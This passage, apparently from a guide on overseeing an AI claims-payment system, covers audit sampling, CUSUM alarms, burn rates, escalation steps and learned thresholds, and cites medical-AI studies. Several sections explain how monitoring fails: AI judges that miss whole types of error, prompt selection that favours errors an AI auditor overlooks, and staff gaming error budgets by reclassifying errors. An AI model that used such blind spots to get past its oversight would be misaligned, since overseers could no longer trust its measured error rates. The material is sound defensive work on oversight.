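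Another reason for caution is that doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using AI, also below the 28.4% before it was introduced. The drop is small enough to be chance. A loss of unaided skill alone wouldn't explain it, though a change in the patients might. Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson, that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

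A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the hospitals removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference well within what chance could produce. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but the gain didn't clearly last once it was removed.

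The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial has weaknesses too, since some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and doctors estimated polyp sizes by eye. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring, but doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons.

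An insurer should neither assume that its clerks will lose their skill nor rule it out. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and asked for proper trials. The claims desk can follow the advice with almost no extra work, because clerks already work out doubtful payments before they see the AI's figure. The accuracy of those first answers is a running measure of unaided skill.

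### Why the review queue isn't enough

Clerks check every escalated payment, but their checks don't measure the error rate among released payments, because the queue contains only cases that the AI doubted or that a fixed rule sent to a person. Suppose the desk releases 1,260 of its 1,800 class B payments each month, and the error rate among them rises from 0.2% to 1% because the AI confidently misreads a new clause. Escaped errors then rise from about 2.5 a month to nearly 13, while the queue looks the same as before.

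Verification bias arises when the result of a first screening determines which cases people verify. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, describe how it would affect British hospitals if the law allowed AI to report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals now find mistakes partly by comparing readings, which they could no longer do for X-rays that radiologists don't read. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays. They also expect radiologists who see only abnormal images to lose some of their sense of what normal looks like, which a few random normal cases in each list could help preserve.

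The desk should audit reviewed payments too, because a clerk's approval doesn't prove that a payment is right. Measuring how often the clerk and the AI agree can't replace the audit, because it doesn't show what share of wrong payments they catch. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct two sets of 100 medical notes. In each, an AI judge agrees with clinicians on 90 notes and misses five unsafe ones. The judge catches 45 of the 50 unsafe notes in one set but none of the five in the other.

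Even experts who audit without seeing the earlier decisions may disagree about what counts as an error. In a study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations, but their agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered was only slight to fair. A second auditor should therefore check every suspected error and a few of the payments that the first auditor passed.

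### Combining the two groups

If the desk draws 300 payments at random from everything it finished in a month, about 210 will be released payments and 90 will be reviewed ones. This is about the same mix as in the whole class, so the sample's error rate is a fair estimate of the class's error rate. These audits use the 50 hours already in the staffing plan. Auditing 160 record changes in class A as well takes another 27 hours and leaves the three reviewers about 89% busy.

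The desk may prefer to audit 150 payments from each group, to learn more about what its reviewers miss. It then has to weight the results by the size of each group:

estimated error rate = share released × error rate in released sample + share reviewed × error rate in reviewed sample

Suppose three months of audits find 1 error in 450 released payments (0.22%) and 5 in 450 reviewed ones (1.11%). Released payments make up 70% of the work and reviewed ones 30%, so the weighted estimate is 0.7 × 0.22% + 0.3 × 1.11%, or 0.49%, just inside the 0.5% budget. Dividing 6 errors by 900 audits gives 0.67% and would wrongly put the class over budget, because reviewed payments make up half of the sample.

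The equal split is close to the most precise one here. For rare errors, the best sample size for each group is proportional to the group's size times the square root of its error rate. That product is about 59 for released payments and 57 for reviewed ones. With only six errors, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.1%.

### What 300 audits can detect

At the budgeted rate of 0.5%, a random audit of 300 payments should find 1.5 errors on average. The actual number varies by chance, so the desk needs an alarm level that is seldom reached by chance alone. If it investigates whenever an audit finds four or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 7% of months. But if the error rate doubles to 1%, the audit will find four or more errors in only about 35% of months, so two months without an alarm are very weak evidence that the error rate is within budget.

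Doubling the audit to 600 payments helps but costs $2,400 a month. An alarm set at six errors would then catch a doubled error rate in 55% of months and give a false alarm in 8%. A doubled rate costs $3,600 a month in additional errors, so the larger audit would be worth paying for only if the rate doubled often.

Software could make each audit cheaper. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that decides for each case whether to ask an AI, a person, or the AI first and then a person, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of all-human and all-AI testing. The method first needs a pilot sample checked by both the AI and people, so that it can allow for the AI's mistakes. Drift can make that sample out of date. An AI auditor may also miss a whole type of error. Abou Mrad and colleagues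 report that eight designs of AI judge did little better than chance at telling a complete medical note from one with a fact removed. People should therefore still audit a random share of the payments.

### Adding up small excesses

The single-month alarm forgets everything at the end of each month. Three errors in a month are unremarkable, but three errors every month are twice the budgeted rate. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

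new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + errors found − 2)

The value 2 lies between the 1.5 errors expected when the error rate is at the budget and the 3 expected if the rate doubles. A good month lowers the total, but never below zero, so a long good period can't offset a later decline in quality. The desk starts a full investigation when the total reaches 4.

| Month | Errors found in 300 audits | Running total |
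|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 (alarm) |

No month in this run reached four errors, so the single-month alarm would not have gone off. But across all the months, the audits found 15 errors in 1,800 payments, and the budget allows nine.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a doubled error rate |
|---|---|---|
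| Four errors in one month | 15 months | 2.8 months |
| Five errors in one month | 54 months | 5.4 months |
| CUSUM total of 4 | 51 months | 4.4 months |

The CUSUM detects the problem a month sooner than the five-error rule, with about the same number of false alarms. But it can't make up for a small sample, and at double the budgeted rate, about 40 additional errors would escape in those 4.4 months.

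Factories have long used these charts, and developers of medical AI have adopted them. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, recommends CUSUM for subtle, gradual changes. One study it describes used the method on recordings for detecting COVID-19, adding up a measure of how far new recordings differed from old ones. The claims desk could run a similar chart on its invoices every day to give auditors an early warning of where to look.

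### Errors that surface months later

The desk finds some errors only when a customer complains or a hospital resends the bill. It should count these by the month it made the payment, because counting them by the month they were found mixes old errors with new ones. But recent months will then look better than they are, because many of their errors haven't been found yet.

Suppose that 40% of the payment errors customers ever report reach the desk within one month and 80% within three. By the end of October, customers have reported 8 errors in July's payments and 4 in September's. That looks like an improvement, but the desk should divide each count by the share of reports that normally arrives by that age:

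expected final reports = reports so far / share normally received by that age

Both months come to 10, so nothing has improved. The correction works only if customers keep complaining at the usual speed. If the insurer adds a complaint button to its app, reports will arrive sooner and recent months will look worse than they are.

Complaints can't replace audits, since hardly anyone reports an overpayment, but the desk can use them to check the auditors. If a complaint proves an error in a payment that an auditor passed, the desk's estimate of escaped errors is probably too low. The desk should also correct the old audit result, even if the correction puts a past month over budget.

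### How fast the budget is going

CUSUM helps to show whether something has changed. To decide how urgently to respond, the desk also needs the burn rate, which compares the speed of spending with the plan:

burn rate = share of the budget used / share of the period gone

At a burn rate of 1, a 30-day budget lasts the full 30 days. At 2 it lasts 15 days, and at 10 it lasts three. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its workbook for reliability engineers, suggests these starting levels for a 30-day budget.

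| Budget used | Within | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Call an engineer at once |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Call an engineer at once |
| 10% | 1 day | 3 | Open a ticket |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket |

Each alert also requires a high burn rate over a second window, usually a twelfth as long as the first, so that the alert stops soon after the fault ends.

These levels suit services with many requests. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, where a single failure uses 13.9% of the 30-day budget and pages an engineer immediately. The claims desk has a similar problem because it audits only one class B payment in six. Each error it finds represents about six errors, or two thirds of the monthly budget, so a weekly burn rate based on audits would jump between zero and an alarming level even when quality had not changed.

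Google's suggestions for quiet services include combining related services and using longer windows. The desk can calculate the burn rate from its audits over the last three months. Class B is allowed 27 errors in that time. If 900 audits find 9 errors, the estimate for the whole class is 54 errors and the burn rate is 2. The window should move forward each month. Google Cloud (2018) recommends a rolling period because the response then depends less on when a fault happens. With a calendar budget, a fault on 31 March would stop counting the next morning.

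However, the desk can count every error caused by a known fault. On the first day of the physiotherapy fault, the AI underpaid 20 customers. This used 2.2 times the monthly error budget in one of the month's 20 working days, a burn rate of 44. That is good reason to stop those payments within the hour.

### What to do when the budget runs out

Google's engineers mainly respond to a spent error budget by freezing changes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a team that has exceeded its budget over the last four weeks to halt all releases except urgent and security fixes. This makes sense for software because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood. But unreleased work piles up during a freeze and tends to break things when releases resume.

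For the claims desk, a freeze on changes would be a poor response by itself. If the AI misreads a new invoice layout, it will keep misreading it during the freeze. The desk has to reduce what the AI may do alone, in steps that match the evidence.

| Step | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The CUSUM total reaches 2, or two errors share a cause | The quality analyst |
| Lower the escalation threshold | The total reaches 4 and the errors lie among payments just below the threshold | The claims manager |
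| Return the class to full review | The three-month budget is spent, or nobody knows how far a fault extends | The duty manager, on the same day |
| Roll back the model or prompt | Results on the reference payments worsened after an update | The system's owner |
| Retest | Before the desk releases anything again | The quality analyst and the head of claims together |

The first step has to take little effort, because chance alone will bring the total to 2 about once a year. The analyst compares the audit errors and searches for other payments with any feature they share. A lower threshold helps only if the AI assigned some uncertainty to the payments it got wrong. If its confidence was high, the desk should go directly to full review. If an update is clearly the cause, the desk should roll back the update first.

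Full review adds 1,260 payments a month, which take 210 hours and cost $10,080 to check. With the desk's other work, this would keep five reviewers 84% busy, so a desk with three needs its reserve staff ready beforehand. Full review also doesn't guarantee that class B meets its error budget, as the figures for the original AI showed.

*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) works through an invented case of a slow fault that partial responses fail to fix. A service with an error budget of 0.1% of requests starts to fail 0.15% of them. Engineers get a ticket after five days and call in the developers after seven. The developers guess at a cause and release a fix on day 16, but it doesn't work, and by then two weeks of daily releases have made it impractical to roll back. The 30-day budget runs out on day 20 and releases stop. By day 60 the 90-day budget is gone too, and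 senior management has to assign more people. The insurer can avoid part of this by changing one thing at a time and keeping the last approved version of the AI ready to run, which may require a clause in the vendor's contract.

Any duty manager should be able to tighten control alone, but two people should have to agree to restore the AI's freedom, and one of them should not be responsible for the automation rate. One good month isn't enough evidence to restore it. Even at twice the budgeted error rate, one audit in five finds no more than one error. And if four errors set off a false alarm, there is a 93% chance that the next month will show three or fewer whatever the manager does, so a useless remedy will usually appear to have worked.

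The desk should therefore require a known cause, a fix, and a new test as large as the one before the original release. The fairer test uses about 2,370 payments, and a class B desk under full review takes about two months to collect that many for experts to check. If the desk has rolled back to a version that already passed, a smaller test can confirm that the old result still applies to today's invoices. Release then resumes with a small random share. If nobody finds the cause, the class stays under review.

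### Ways to cheat the budget

The simplest way to hide an overspent budget is to call an error something else. In the six-month run above, if someone had blamed one of the last three errors on "an unclear letter from the customer", the total would have stopped at 3 and no alarm would have sounded. That one mislabelled error would represent about six wrong payments. Under Thurgood's policy, a team must work on reliability if wrongly categorised errors kept it within budget, and disputes over the count go to the chief technology officer. At the insurer, disputes should go to someone outside the claims department, and a second auditor should recheck every case reclassified as "not an error".

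A manager can also bring a class within budget by moving its difficult work to a class with a looser budget. Suppose class B has 1,800 payments and a budget of 9 errors a month. The 180 payments with foreign-language bills produce 12 errors and the other 1,620 produce 3, so the class is 6 over budget. If the manager reclassifies the 180 as class A, class B has 3 errors against an allowance of about 8, and class A has 132 against about 164. Both classes are now within budget, but the same 15 customers still receive the wrong amount. The harm scores should therefore determine the class, someone independent should approve any move, and past errors should stay in the class where they occurred. Reporting the total loss in dollars also reveals the problem, because reclassifying a payment doesn't change the cost of an error in it.

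Measures can also go wrong when everyone is honest. If the desk tries many prompts and keeps the one that an AI auditor scores highest, it will tend to select for errors that the auditor overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to an AI judge, but also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. When a judge from another model family scored the safety gain, it was only 13.1 points. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that independent assessors compare the new version with the old one on cases not used to develop it, and that the organisation set rollback criteria in advance that apply even if the judge's scores improve.

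### Letting feedback move the threshold

Reviewers' decisions could also update the threshold continuously. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system called CARE that does this. It compares the AI's past answers with people's and uses the differences to correct new predictions and their confidence. A correction learned from one case also applies to similar ones. CARE then calculates how confident the corrected AI must be in each case and sends cases below that level to a person, along with some others it would learn the most from.

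In tests on driving, hate speech, robot safety and workplace hazards, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods it was compared with. On workplace hazard videos with an error tolerance of 5%, it sent 21.7% of cases to people, while a method that only adjusted the threshold sent 57.1%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong final decision stays below the chosen tolerance at every step, even as the system learns.

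The proof assumes that the source of cases doesn't change and that people are always right, so it doesn't apply when cases drift or tired reviewers make mistakes. The experiments didn't test the effect of reviewer mistakes, because they used the datasets' reference labels as the human answers.

Suppose a group of 500 payments contains 18 errors, a rate of 3.6%, and reviewers catch half of them. A system that learns from the reviewers records 9 errors, a rate of 1.8%. That is below the class B threshold of 2%, so the system starts to release the whole group, and all 18 errors escape instead of 9. Few of these payments now reach a reviewer, so the system gets little new evidence to correct its estimate. The additional cases that CARE selects for learning don't solve this, because the same reviewers judge them.

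Feedback can also be biased against the AI. If clerks wrongly reduce payments on foreign bills, the system will learn to do the same and may also reduce payments on similar bills that no clerk has handled. Its measured error rate would still look very low, because agreement with the clerks counts as correct.

The desk should therefore update its error estimates only from audited answers. If it has to use ordinary reviews, it can divide the errors found by the catch rate measured with seeded errors, which corrects the 9 recorded errors to 18. A new threshold should also pass its own test before it takes effect. This will be slow in class B, where a year of audits at the budgeted rate finds only about 18 errors. That many errors is enough to revise one threshold once a year, but far too few for software to adjust a separate threshold for every kind of invoice each week.
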